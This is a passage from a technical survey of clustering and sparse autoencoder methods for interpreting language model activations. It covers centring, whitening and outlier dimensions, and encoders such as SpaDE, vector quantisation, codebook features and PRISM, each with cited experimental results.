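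The case for clustering by angle comes from older work on text, in which vectors recorded how often each word appeared in a document. A long document has larger counts than a short one on the same subject, and rescaling the vectors to unit length removes this bias. *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues, 2005) gave the practice a probabilistic basis by modelling each cluster as a distribution on the sphere with density proportional to $e^{\kappa \langle \mu, x \rangle}$, where $\mu$ is the mean direction and $\kappa$ determines how tightly the cluster concentrates around it. Spherical k-means is a special case in which all clusters have the same $\kappa$. Letting $\kappa$ vary gave better clusters on text and gene-expression data, especially when the clusters overlapped or differed greatly in size. The length of a language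 model activation is less obviously a nuisance than the length of a document.

### The shared offset

The angle between two vectors depends on where the origin is. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Their Euclidean distance is 2 before and after. Centring therefore does not affect ordinary k-means, which depends only on differences between vectors, but it can substantially change a clustering by angle.

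Activations resemble the uncentred pair. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and close to 1 in the last layer. One can estimate how large an offset this implies. Suppose each activation is a common offset $m$ plus an individual part of length $s$, and that the individual parts are roughly perpendicular to the offset and to each other. The cosine between two activations is then about

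$$\frac{\lVert m \rVert_2^2}{\lVert m \rVert_2^2 + s^2}.$$

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each vocabulary item and measures how far these averages lie from their common centre. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, the typical distance is about 0.8 times the length of the centre, which by the formula implies a cosine of 0.61, close to what Ethayarajh measured. In the last layer the ratio falls to 0.3, which implies a cosine of 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2 the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, which implies a cosine of about 0.7. Individual activations vary more than averages do, so these cosine estimates are probably a little high.

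The size of the effect differs between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but around 0.8 for a Pythia model. A cosine of 0.7 would be unusually high in the first two models but below average in the third, so the same similarity threshold can't be used for all three. A high average cosine is also a poor indicator of how evenly the activations spread around their mean. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also reports IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread over the dimensions and doesn't change when the mean shifts.

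Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, call the problem the "galaxy-far-away" effect because, seen from Earth, all the stars in a distant galaxy lie in almost the same direction, however far apart they are. For k-means centroids from layer 6 of Pythia-160m, the average cosine between centroids was 0.362 without centring and 0.002 with it. The offset can also distort comparisons between dictionaries, because entries that have only the offset in common look alike. Brzozowski and Chung found that the public code for archetypal SAEs, whose entries are weighted averages of k-means centroids, neither centred nor standardised the activations, although the original paper said that they were standardised.

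Centring activations before rescaling them to unit length can exaggerate small differences. The vectors (10, 0.01) and (10, −0.01) are almost identical, but subtracting a mean of (10, 0) and rescaling moves them to opposite points on the unit sphere. Activations near the mean then count as much as those far from it.

Centring can also make the relevant comparisons worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested how well similarities between a language model's activations for 169 demographic groups, such as combinations of age and party, matched survey data. Centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 when all pairs were pooled, but lowered it within each of the three types of group checked, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The study left the activations uncentred because it needed comparisons within types. The pooled result is arguably closer to the task of a dictionary meant to cover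 general text, but subtracting an overall mean may not help when dividing up one narrow kind of activation.

### Dominant dimensions

Some activations also have a few coordinates so large that they dominate any comparison. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found such coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate out of 768 averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Cosine similarities computed without that coordinate explained less than 3% of the variance in the original ones, so it had almost entirely determined which pairs of tokens counted as similar. Euclidean distance was affected in the same way. The problem was mostly confined to later layers.

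These coordinates affected the similarity measures far more than the models' predictions. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, though the gap between the two effects was smaller in BERT. The coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, so clusters built on raw activations from these layers could largely reflect punctuation and position.

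Newer models have extreme values too. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) documents them in the layer outputs of LLaMA2-7B, and *OffQ* (2026) describes the outliers in current models as sparse but extremely large. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the inputs to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-0.6B during training and traced many of the outliers to the shared offset. The mean vector grew relative to the activations as a whole and stayed closely aligned with their leading singular direction. By late training, the mean accounted for about 95% of the squared size of a typical top-0.1% value in deep layers, up from almost nothing at the start. For activations like these, centring removes the offset and most of the outliers together.

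Centring fails when a dominant coordinate also varies a lot. Consider the four points (±50, ±1). Their mean is already zero, so centring changes nothing, and the cosine between (50, 1) and (50, −1) stays at 0.999 because the first coordinate is so much larger than the second. Timkey and van Schijndel found this problem in real models when they compared cosine similarities with people's ratings of how alike two words are. Centring improved the match in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates had exceptionally high variance. Standardisation, which subtracts the mean and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, was the most successful remedy. It turns the four points into (±1, ±1), and the cosine between the first pair, now (1, 1) and (1, −1), falls to 0.

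Brzozowski and Chung object that standardisation depends on an arbitrary coordinate system. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees preserves the distances and angles between them but gives both coordinates the same standard deviation. Standardisation then shrinks both coordinates equally, and the cosine stays at 0.999. Standardisation works only if the dominant directions line up with individual coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel's results suggest that this is often true in the models they tested, which is a practical reason to use standardisation, though it may not work for other models. Brzozowski and Chung consider centring sufficient for valid cosine comparisons, but centring doesn't address directions with very high variance.

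### Whitening

Whitening removes the dependence on coordinates by rescaling the data along its own main directions of variation. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the method factors it as $\Sigma = E \Lambda E^{\top}$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. The whitened activation is

$$\Lambda^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \bar{x}).$$

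After whitening, every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The four points become (±1, ±1), up to a rotation, whether or not they were rotated first. Applying any invertible linear map to the original activations leaves the distances between whitened activations unchanged, whereas only rotations and uniform scaling preserve ordinary angles and relative distances.

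Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on SAEs rather than on clusters. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 entries on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and undid the whitening before calculating the reconstruction error. The accuracy of predicting a property of a text from one entry rose from about 0.76 to 0.81 for both kinds of SAE. Explained variance fell from 0.81 to 0.77 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK SAEs. Two measures of how cleanly the entries separate concepts improved greatly for ReLU SAEs but did not change significantly for TopK SAEs, which are closer to k-means because they fix the number of active entries.

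Sarawatula and Klindt note that some of the directions that whitening amplifies may be noise. This risk looks greater for clustering, because Euclidean distance adds up the differences along every direction, while an SAE's active entries need not depend on a noisy direction. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so if ten of them separate the groups of interest, those ten contribute only about 0.4% of the average squared distance after full whitening. Removing or shrinking only the few directions with the most variance would be a more cautious correction. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the top seven principal components generally helped, though not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Whitening also applies one covariance matrix to the whole dataset, while mixtures of factor analyzers fit a separate one to each cluster.

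### Choices in recent work

Exemplar Partitioning, a method that uses observed activations as entries, compares them by centred cosine. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives two reasons. Researchers commonly assume that features are directions, so the angle between activations should matter and their magnitude should not, and without centring the shared offset makes any two activations look similar. The centre is not quite the ordinary mean. Rumbelow rescales a sample of activations to length one, averages them, takes the direction $v$ of the result, and multiplies $v$ by the average projection of the original activations onto it. This is the same as projecting the mean activation $\bar{x}$ onto $v$:

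$$\mu = \langle \bar{x}, v \rangle \, v.$$

Every activation counts equally in the direction $v$, so a few very long ones cannot dominate it. Subtracting $\mu$ leaves any part of the mean perpendicular to $v$. Each activation is then divided by its new length, giving $(x - \mu)/\lVert x - \mu \rVert_2$.

Another method subtracts the ordinary mean, rescales to length one and runs standard k-means. This removes the offset and the differences in length, but it still favours tight or loose clusters, as described above, unless the centroids are also rescaled. Heimersheim's main k-means runs on Pythia-70M used plain Euclidean distance. The hierarchical clustering that Dalvi and colleagues applied to BERT also uses Euclidean distance, because Ward's criterion is a squared error. SpaDE, an SAE from Hindupur and colleagues, computes Euclidean distances inside its encoder.

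Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, use angles to decide which layers of a model can share an SAE. They reason that activations pointing in similar directions should use similar SAE entries, because entries usually have length one and an entry's coefficient is therefore proportional to the cosine of its angle with the activation. This holds for activations of equal length, though the encoder's offsets complicate it. In three Pythia models, grouping layers by angle left less variance unexplained than spacing the groups evenly, for example 0.108 against 0.114 in Pythia-160M. They did not try grouping by Euclidean distance.

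Rumbelow acknowledges that other measures would produce different dictionaries and leaves the comparison to future work. So far, the direct comparisons of distance and angle come from other tasks, and they favour different measures. *N-GRPO* (2026) describes a training method that mixes token embeddings with their neighbours. Choosing the neighbours by cosine rather than Euclidean distance gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model better average results on mathematics benchmarks. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) used the movement of activations between tokens and layers to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine for the Qwen3 reasoning models, where cosine between successive tokens often did worse than chance. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, cosine was sometimes as good or better.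 The length of some activations evidently carries information, but these results don't show whether using it would make clusters more meaningful.

Switching to cosine does not solve every problem with distance either. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) looked for hubs, items that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others. With Euclidean distance, the hubs were junk tokens, unlikely to be similar in meaning to so many neighbours. Distances also bunched together, leaving few pairs that were clearly close. This happened even after rescaling the vectors to length one, which makes Euclidean distance rank pairs exactly as cosine does.

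Heimersheim's top-1 variant comes closer to a test on clusters. It explained slightly more variance than plain k-means, but its free coefficients could account for the gain. Comparing methods by explained variance would also favour Euclidean k-means, because it minimises squared error directly and spherical k-means does not. A fair comparison would change only the similarity measure and keep the activations, dictionary size and starting entries fixed. It would judge the clusters by a criterion that none of the methods optimises, such as whether people can tell what the members have in common.

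## Encoders and losses that make learned entries act like clusters

The positions of the entries determine every region in k-means, but in an SAE the encoder determines which entries are active, and most encoders produce regions very different from those of k-means. Several methods try to get clusters from SAE-style training. Some change the encoder so that an entry responds only to nearby activations, while others add loss terms that pull the entries toward the activations.

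### Where an entry is active

Hindupur and colleagues call the set of activations that give an entry a non-zero coefficient the entry's receptive field, a term from neuroscience. The field's shape depends on the non-linear function that the encoder applies to the entries' scores, which are usually $\langle w_i, x \rangle + b_i$. The table shows what four such functions do to the scores (1.2, 0.8, −1).

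| Function | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keep positive scores and set the rest to zero | (1.2, 0.8, 0) |
| JumpReLU | Keep scores above a learned threshold (here 1) and set the rest to zero | (1.2, 0, 0) |
| TopK | Keep the $k$ largest positive scores (here $k = 1$) and set the rest to zero | (1.2, 0, 0) |
| Sparsemax | Find the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to one | (0.7, 0.3, 0) |

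A ReLU entry is active wherever its score is positive, so its receptive field is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU shifts the boundary, but the receptive field is still a half-space. With TopK, an entry is active only if its score is among the k highest. In the version that Hindupur and colleagues analyse, the scores have no offsets, so doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. A TopK entry's receptive field therefore consists of flat-sided cones that start at the origin.

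For an entry to be active on only one concept, that concept must occupy a region that fits the entry's receptive field. ReLU and JumpReLU therefore suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all the others. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and, because $k$ is fixed, concepts that all need the same number of active entries.

If three groups of activations lie on one ray, at distances of 1, 5 and 9 from the origin, no single ReLU entry can isolate the middle group, because every half-space that contains it also contains at least one of the others. TopK without offsets can't separate any of the three groups, because they share a direction. K-means with entries at 1, 5 and 9 separates them.

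The result for TopK assumes that entries don't have their own offsets. A top-1 SAE with a free offset for each entry can divide activation space exactly as k-means does. Typical TopK implementations have only one shared offset, which they subtract from the activation before encoding. This moves the tips of the cones, but the regions are still cones.

The argument also applies only to individual entries. One ReLU entry could activate on everything beyond a distance of 3 and another on everything within 7, so only the middle group would activate both. Someone reading the entries individually would miss this.

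Flat boundaries are also less restrictive in high dimensions. In a plane, a straight line can separate any one of three points from the other two if the points aren't in a row, but a fourth point may fall inside the triangle, where no line can isolate it. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any one of 4,097 points in general position from the rest. So the limits of half-spaces matter mainly when concepts are arranged in a special way, such as features that differ only in magnitude, which Hindupur and colleagues cite as a known case.

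### SpaDE: distances and weights that add up to one

SpaDE, short for "sparsemax distance encoder", is the SAE that Hindupur and colleagues designed to avoid these restrictions. Each entry has a location $w_i$ in activation space, and the encoder works in three steps:

1. Compute the squared distance $\lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2$ from the activation to each location.
2. Multiply the distances by $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number learned during training. The nearest entry now has the highest score.
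3. Apply sparsemax to the scores.

If $M$ is the set of active entries and $s_i$ is the score of entry $i$, sparsemax gives the weights

$$z_i = \max\left(0,\; s_i - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} s_j + \frac{1}{|M|}\right).$$

Suppose the squared distances from an input to three SpaDE dictionary entries are 1, 1.5 and 4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the entries' weights are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and with $\lambda = 2$ the nearest entry takes the full weight of 1. In general, only the nearest entry is active if every other squared distance is larger by at least $1/\lambda$. For large $\lambda$, SpaDE therefore divides the space much as k-means does, except in thin strips along the boundaries, where more than one entry is active.

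The decoder adds up the dictionary entries with these weights, which sum to one. The result is a weighted average, so SpaDE treats entries as points. The code is a piecewise linear function of the activation even though the scores use squared distances, because the term $\lVert x \rVert_2^2$ appears in every score and cancels. This leaves a ReLU SAE whose weights and offsets depend on which entries are active.

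SpaDE replaces the usual sparsity penalty, which would be useless here because the coefficients always add up to one. It uses one from an earlier method called K-Deep Simplex, which weights each coefficient by a distance:

$$\gamma \sum_i z_i \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single active entry, the sum is the k-means error for that activation. To see what it does with several, suppose that the decoder's entries are at the same locations as the encoder's, so that the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i w_i$. Then

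$$\sum_i z_i \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2 = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \sum_i z_i \lVert w_i - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

The second term on the right measures how widely the active entries are spread. Entries at 10 and −10, weighted one half each, reconstruct an activation at 0 perfectly, but their spread is 100. Entries at 1 and −1 with the same weights also reconstruct it perfectly, with a spread of 1. The reconstruction error is zero for both pairs, but the penalty is much smaller for the pair nearer the data. In practice the decoder's entries can move away from the encoder's, so the identity holds only roughly.

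### Tests of SpaDE

The first test used six round clusters in the plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. A straight line can separate each far cluster from the rest, but none of the near ones. Hindupur and colleagues scored each entry with F1, which combines precision (the share of the points activating the entry that belong to the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster that activates it). ReLU and JumpReLU reached 1.0 on a far cluster but at most 0.5 on a near one. An entry scores 0.5 if it activates on every point in the near cluster and in two others of the same size. TopK did rather poorly on both near and far clusters, and SpaDE reached 1.0 on both.

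TopK still had the lowest reconstruction error. It used two entries as perpendicular axes and described every point by its coordinates, which is accurate but ignores the clusters. The TopK SAEs in this test had between 4 and 64 active entries, more than the two needed to locate a point in a plane. The result therefore doesn't apply to a top-1 SAE, the version closest to clustering. The comparison also left out k-means, which might well have found six clusters this clean.

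For the second test, Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters in 128 dimensions that varied internally along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was greater than its number of directions. The other SAEs could use more entries for the more complex clusters, and at one setting the number of active SpaDE entries matched the number of directions almost perfectly. SpaDE mixes many entries to cover a complex cluster, which is good for reconstruction but far from one entry per cluster. Even in two dimensions, it sometimes split a cluster in two.

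The most relevant test for language models used a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional activations, trained on sentences from an English-like artificial grammar. The activations formed clusters by part of speech. The best SpaDE entries identified parts of speech with an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. SpaDE was also the only SAE without entries that tended to be active together across different parts of speech. Hindupur and colleagues tuned the other SAEs on this task but reused SpaDE's penalty setting from the toy data, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the other SAEs.

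On DINOv2 image-model activations for pictures from ten classes, SpaDE's entries best matched single classes, with a perfect F1 for tench, English springers, French horns and petrol pumps. Some of its entries still responded to several classes. All four tests used mutually exclusive concepts, since each word had one part of speech and each picture one class, and such data suit a method based on location. Overlapping concepts would be a harder test, as with *rouge*, which is both French and a colour.

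### A comparison on Othello

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested how well SpaDE and seven other kinds of SAE could help detect illegal Othello moves without training a classifier. They used activations from OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves. These activations tend to change less than usual from one move to the next after an illegal move, so they gave smaller changes higher scores. With raw activations, a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time. Using SAE codes instead raised this to about 75% for the best type, the gated SAE, which computes separately whether an entry is active and how strongly. SpaDE and its cosine variant both did worse than the gated SAE.

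The cosine variant, CosineSpaDE, scores each entry by its cosine with the activation. Its penalty is $\sum_i z_i (1 - \cos(x, w_i))$. CosineSpaDE has no counterpart to $\lambda$, which is a serious limitation because sparsemax activates a single entry only if its score is at least 1 higher than every other. With thousands of entries, the highest cosine almost never leads by that much. In the experiments, the average number of active entries stayed between 16 and 183 however strong the penalty was, so CosineSpaDE can't act as a clustering method as it stands. Multiplying the cosines by a learned constant would probably fix this.

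For a fair comparison, Cao and colleagues chose versions of the eight SAEs with similar numbers of active entries. They aimed for 219 out of 8,192 and got between 184 and 260. With about 200 active entries, SpaDE gives each an average weight of about 0.005, so it was not working as a clustering method here either. An Othello position is also a combination of 64 squares, each with its own contents, so sums of features should describe it better than clusters.

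Other differences between the SAEs make the ranking hard to interpret. Five of the eight came from an earlier project that trained on raw activations. Cao and colleagues trained the other three, including both distance-based ones, on standardised activations. The SAEs also varied greatly in quality, with F1 scores for reconstructing the board from their entries ranging from 0.46 to 0.94.

### Blobs in the plane

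A top-1 SAE may fail to find clusters even in data made up entirely of clusters. In one informal experiment, the experimenter generated two-dimensional points in visibly separate groups and trained small SAEs with as many entries as groups. Because an SAE can do little with two raw coordinates, the experimenter first converted each point into 100 numbers measuring its closeness to 100 reference points. The training loss included a term to revive unused entries.

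The typical run was almost perfect on five round blobs and on ten randomly placed ovals. On a grid of 18 blobs, the SAE found several groups but confused others. On lollipop shapes, it separated the heads from the sticks but put the boundaries in the wrong places. The experimenter also tried to infer the number of groups by adding entries until the reconstruction error stopped improving, which worked only for the five blobs.

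A top-1 SAE with offsets can produce k-means regions, so the weak point here seems to be training. The decoder vectors made sense, with large values for the reference points inside a group, but the encoder vectors did not. Assigning points by their overlap with the decoder vectors, together with using more reference points and a broader measure of closeness, gave good results even on the grid. The 100 closeness measurements may explain much of this success, though, because they turn groups of nearby points into distinct directions. The experiment didn't include a standard clustering algorithm for comparison.

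### Dropping the encoder

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses a method that falls between clustering and SAEs. It approximates a matrix $A$, whose columns are activations, by a product $ZY$. The columns of $Z$ are the entries, which may contain negative numbers, and $Y$ holds nonnegative coefficients. The method would be k-means if each column of $Y$ contained a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and it would be close to an SAE if an encoder computed $Y$ from $A$. Instead, the algorithm updates $Z$ and $Y$ in turn, much as Lloyd's algorithm alternates between entries and assignments. Shafran and colleagues applied it to neuron activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, with 100 to 400 entries. Over three quarters of the entries responded more to new sentences about their supposed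 concept than to neutral sentences. The entries did about as well on this test as public SAEs, and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data, although Shafran and colleagues think more tuning could improve those small SAEs.

### Vector quantisation

Vector quantisation keeps the encoder but replaces its output with a single dictionary entry, called a code. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the version that most later work builds on, for images, sound and video. An encoder turns the input $x$ into a vector $h$, the method replaces $h$ with the nearest code $e$, and a decoder reconstructs $x$ from $e$ alone.

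Gradient descent can't train this directly, because a small change in $h$ normally leaves the nearest code the same, so the gradient through the choice is zero. The straight-through estimator instead takes the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to $e$ and applies it to $h$, as if the two were the same vector. If moving $e$ slightly in some direction would reduce the reconstruction error, the encoder learns to move $h$ in that direction.

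This trick gives the codes themselves no gradient, so the loss needs further terms. With squared error for the reconstruction, it is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lVert \mathrm{sg}[h] - e \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \beta \lVert h - \mathrm{sg}[e] \rVert_2^2.$$

The stop-gradient operator sg treats whatever is inside it as a constant. The reconstruction error trains the decoder and, through the straight-through estimator, the encoder. The middle term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the code. Without it, the encoder's outputs could keep growing while the codes lag behind. The commitment loss also helps because copying the gradient from $e$ to $h$ is accurate only if the two are close (*Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, 2023). Van den Oord and colleagues used $\beta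 = 0.25$ and got similar results for values from 0.1 to 2.0.

For a fixed assignment, the codebook loss is lowest when each code is the mean of the encoder outputs assigned to it. Vector quantisation is therefore k-means in a space that changes as the encoder trains. If we remove the encoder and decoder, so that $h = x$ and $\hat{x} = e$, it reduces to ordinary k-means, carried out in small steps. But with a flexible encoder, two activations can share a code even if they are not close in the original space.

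### Changing the model to fit the codes

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) built codes into the language model itself. At chosen points inside each layer, they replaced the activation with the sum of the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to it. The codes have no coefficients, so each is either on or off. They then fine-tuned the whole model with its usual next-token loss, plus a squared error that keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. Without the squared error, the codes would tend to grow and make training unstable, because cosine similarity ignores length.

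For a test with known answers, Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on random walks through a network of 100 numbered states. With one code per activation, some codes in the feed-forward layers represented individual states, although each of those layers had only 128 neurons. These codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Swapping in the codes for another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to those for the new state.

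However, the codes made the model less accurate. The original model chose a valid next state 97% of the time. With a single code at each attention head and feed-forward layer, this fell to 64%, and it took 128 codes at a time to bring it back to 96%. When only the attention heads had codebooks, one code was enough to reach similar accuracy.

The same trade-off appeared in a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. With eight codes active at each attention head, the model's loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as that of an ordinary 160-million-parameter model. The codes still gave good control over the output. Forcing the football codes to be active raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%.

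Tamkin and colleagues also tried training the codes while keeping the model fixed, and the results were much worse. The codes therefore describe a model that has adapted to them. That model may represent things differently from the original, which is a problem for anyone who wants to study an existing model.

The later *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* returns to frozen models. It trains a codebook on last-layer activations and never feeds the reconstructions back into the model, so poor reconstructions can't harm the model's performance. The encoder is mostly a linear map with a small non-linear correction, which keeps its outputs close to the original geometry. The method updates each code with a moving average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, instead of using the codebook loss. The evaluation measured how much the model's confidence on text classification tasks changed after removing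 the direction of an activation's concept. The codebook produced a larger change than both k-means and hierarchical clustering in six of nine settings. For Llama-2-7B-chat on toxic comments, the change was 0.123 with the codebook, 0.050 with k-means and 0.080 with hierarchical clustering. For RoBERTa, the methods never differed by more than 0.02.

The k-means baseline fitted its clusters by distance but assigned new activations to them by cosine, and this mismatch may account for part of the gap. The comparison with SAEs is also uneven, because the codebook learned from the task's training data while the SAE was a ready-made, general-purpose one. On toxic comments with a Qwen model, the codebook changed the confidence by 0.304, against 0.093 for groups based on each activation's strongest SAE entry. The learned encoder adds little. Replacing its non-linear part with a linear map reduced the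 effect on film reviews only from 0.090 to 0.078 for Qwen and from 0.493 to 0.487 for RoBERTa.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) shows how context can affect which code a token gets. In film reviews, the word *entertainment* got one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Of the tokens with the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of those with the second came from positive reviews. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, between 60% and 76% of a code's tokens typically shared a label, which is more than expected by chance. Label purity is a narrow test, because a coherent code, such as one for film genres, could appear equally often in positive and negative reviews.

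### PRISM: anchoring entries to the data

PRISM, a language model architecture from Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, goes further than fine-tuning and trains the model and its dictionary together from the start. The aim is to trace each prediction to groups of training examples. PRISM computes the cosine between the final activation $x_t$ at position $t$ and each entry $p_i$, sets negative values to zero, and keeps the $k$ largest. These cosines are the coefficients $a_{t,i}$, and the reconstruction is

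$$\hat{x}_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\, p_i.$$

The model predicts the next token from the reconstruction plus the residual $x_t - \hat{x}_t$, so it loses no information. Since the last step is linear, each active entry adds its own term to the score of every possible next token.

Two of the four terms in the loss, the usual next-token loss and the squared length of the residual, reward entries that combine well, even if the entries don't resemble any activation. Suppose that all activations equal (1, 1). The entries (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) each point 45 degrees away from the activations, a cosine of 0.71, but 0.71 times their sum reconstructs the activations perfectly. With 16 perpendicular entries that contribute equally, each cosine could be as low as 0.25. Such an entry is hard to interpret by looking at the activations that match it best, because none of them match it well.

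The remaining two terms anchor the entries. For a batch of $T$ tokens, training tries to increase

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_t a_{t,i}$$

and

$$R_2 = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i a_{t,i}.$$

$R_1$ pulls each entry towards the activation it matches best, so that no entry stays far from the data. Alone, it would let all the entries gather around one common kind of activation. $R_2$ pulls each activation and its best-matching entry together, so the entries have to cover the data. $R_2$ is essentially the spherical k-means objective, except that the activations can also move, because the same loss trains the rest of the model.

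Ley and colleagues tested the anchoring terms on a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, using 1,024 entries. Coverage in the table is $R_1$ measured over a large set of held-out text. Target rank measures how specific the entries are. It is the average position of the correct next token in each active entry's list of favoured tokens, weighted by how much each entry contributed.

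| Anchoring | Active entries | Next-token loss | Coverage | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 61.6 |
| Mild | 16 | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 16 | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 15.4 |
| Strong | 16 | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 11.7 |
| Standard | 8 | 1.2528 | 0.989 | 5.3 |
| Standard | 64 | 1.2462 | 0.987 | 43.1 |

Without the anchoring terms, the average entry had a cosine of only 0.18 with its closest activation. Mild anchoring raised this to 0.94 with almost no increase in loss. The improvement in target rank is better evidence than the rise in coverage, because the loss rewards coverage directly but does not reward target rank. In a story about a birthday cake, the entry that contributed most favoured *tiger*, *gorilla* and *child* without anchoring, and *cake*, *pastry* and *batter* with standard anchoring.

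Using fewer active entries also made them more specific, as one would expect if each has to contribute more. The model also relied heavily on its entries. Removing their contribution under the standard settings raised the loss by about 8, compared with 0.6 for removing the residual. In larger versions with up to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests was either higher than that of comparable ordinary models or at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

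PRISM's entries still don't divide the activations into discrete clusters. With anchoring, 26.8% of random token pairs had no active entries in common, up from 6.6% without it. If each token used a random 16 of the 1,024 entries, the figure would be about 78%, so some entries must be active for a large share of tokens. PRISM also computes cosine similarity without centring the activations, so an offset shared by all of them would raise both $R_1$ and $R_2$ without making the groups more distinct.

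Ley and colleagues also tried adding entries to an ordinary, already trained model, which is closer to how researchers use dictionaries. They kept the model's main body fixed and trained the entries, the output layer and, in some runs, a small adapter in front of the entries. With the adapter and all four loss terms, $R_1$ reached 0.36 and $R_2$ reached 0.32, compared with 0.99 and 0.87 for PRISM trained from scratch. Dropping $R_2$ from the loss improved $R_1$ to 0.47 but lowered $R_2$ to 0.26, so the two terms compete.

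Ley and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the clearest structure appears only when the model and the entries are trained together. However, a cosine of about 0.3 between an activation and the best of 1,024 entries is very low, and k-means on the same activations would almost certainly give a higher cosine. PRISM's entries start as random vectors, and neither anchoring term updates an entry that is outside the top $k$ for every token in a batch. Poor optimisation could therefore explain much of the gap, even if the ordinary model's activations do form clusters.

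## Clusters with an internal shape: mixtures of factor analyzers

K-means describes every member of a cluster by the same centroid. If one cluster holds the activations for the word *National*, then *National* is described identically in "National Hockey League" and "National Register of Historic Places", and any difference between the two activations becomes reconstruction error. Adding clusters would reduce this error, but only by splitting the group into smaller clusters without recording how they are related.

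The variation inside a group may be simple enough to describe directly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that 14 principal components explain 90% of the variance in GPT-2 activations on prompts containing words for times, and 33 do so for words for places. Both numbers are small compared with the number of coordinates in GPT-2's activations, which is at least 768. However, the prompts were controlled, and ordinary text would probably vary in more ways.

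The local PCA of Budd and colleagues adds a few directions to each centroid. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) also gives each cluster a few directions, but does so within a probability model. Ghahramani and Hinton derived an exact EM algorithm for fitting it in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (1996), and Shafran, Ronen and colleagues applied it to language models in *From Directions to Regions* (2026).

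### How the model generates an activation

Factor analysis comes from psychology, where it explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. The mixture gives each of $K$ clusters its own factors and treats an activation as the outcome of four steps:

1. Choose a cluster $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the cluster's mixture weight.
2. Draw $R$ numbers $z$, the factors, independently from a standard normal distribution.
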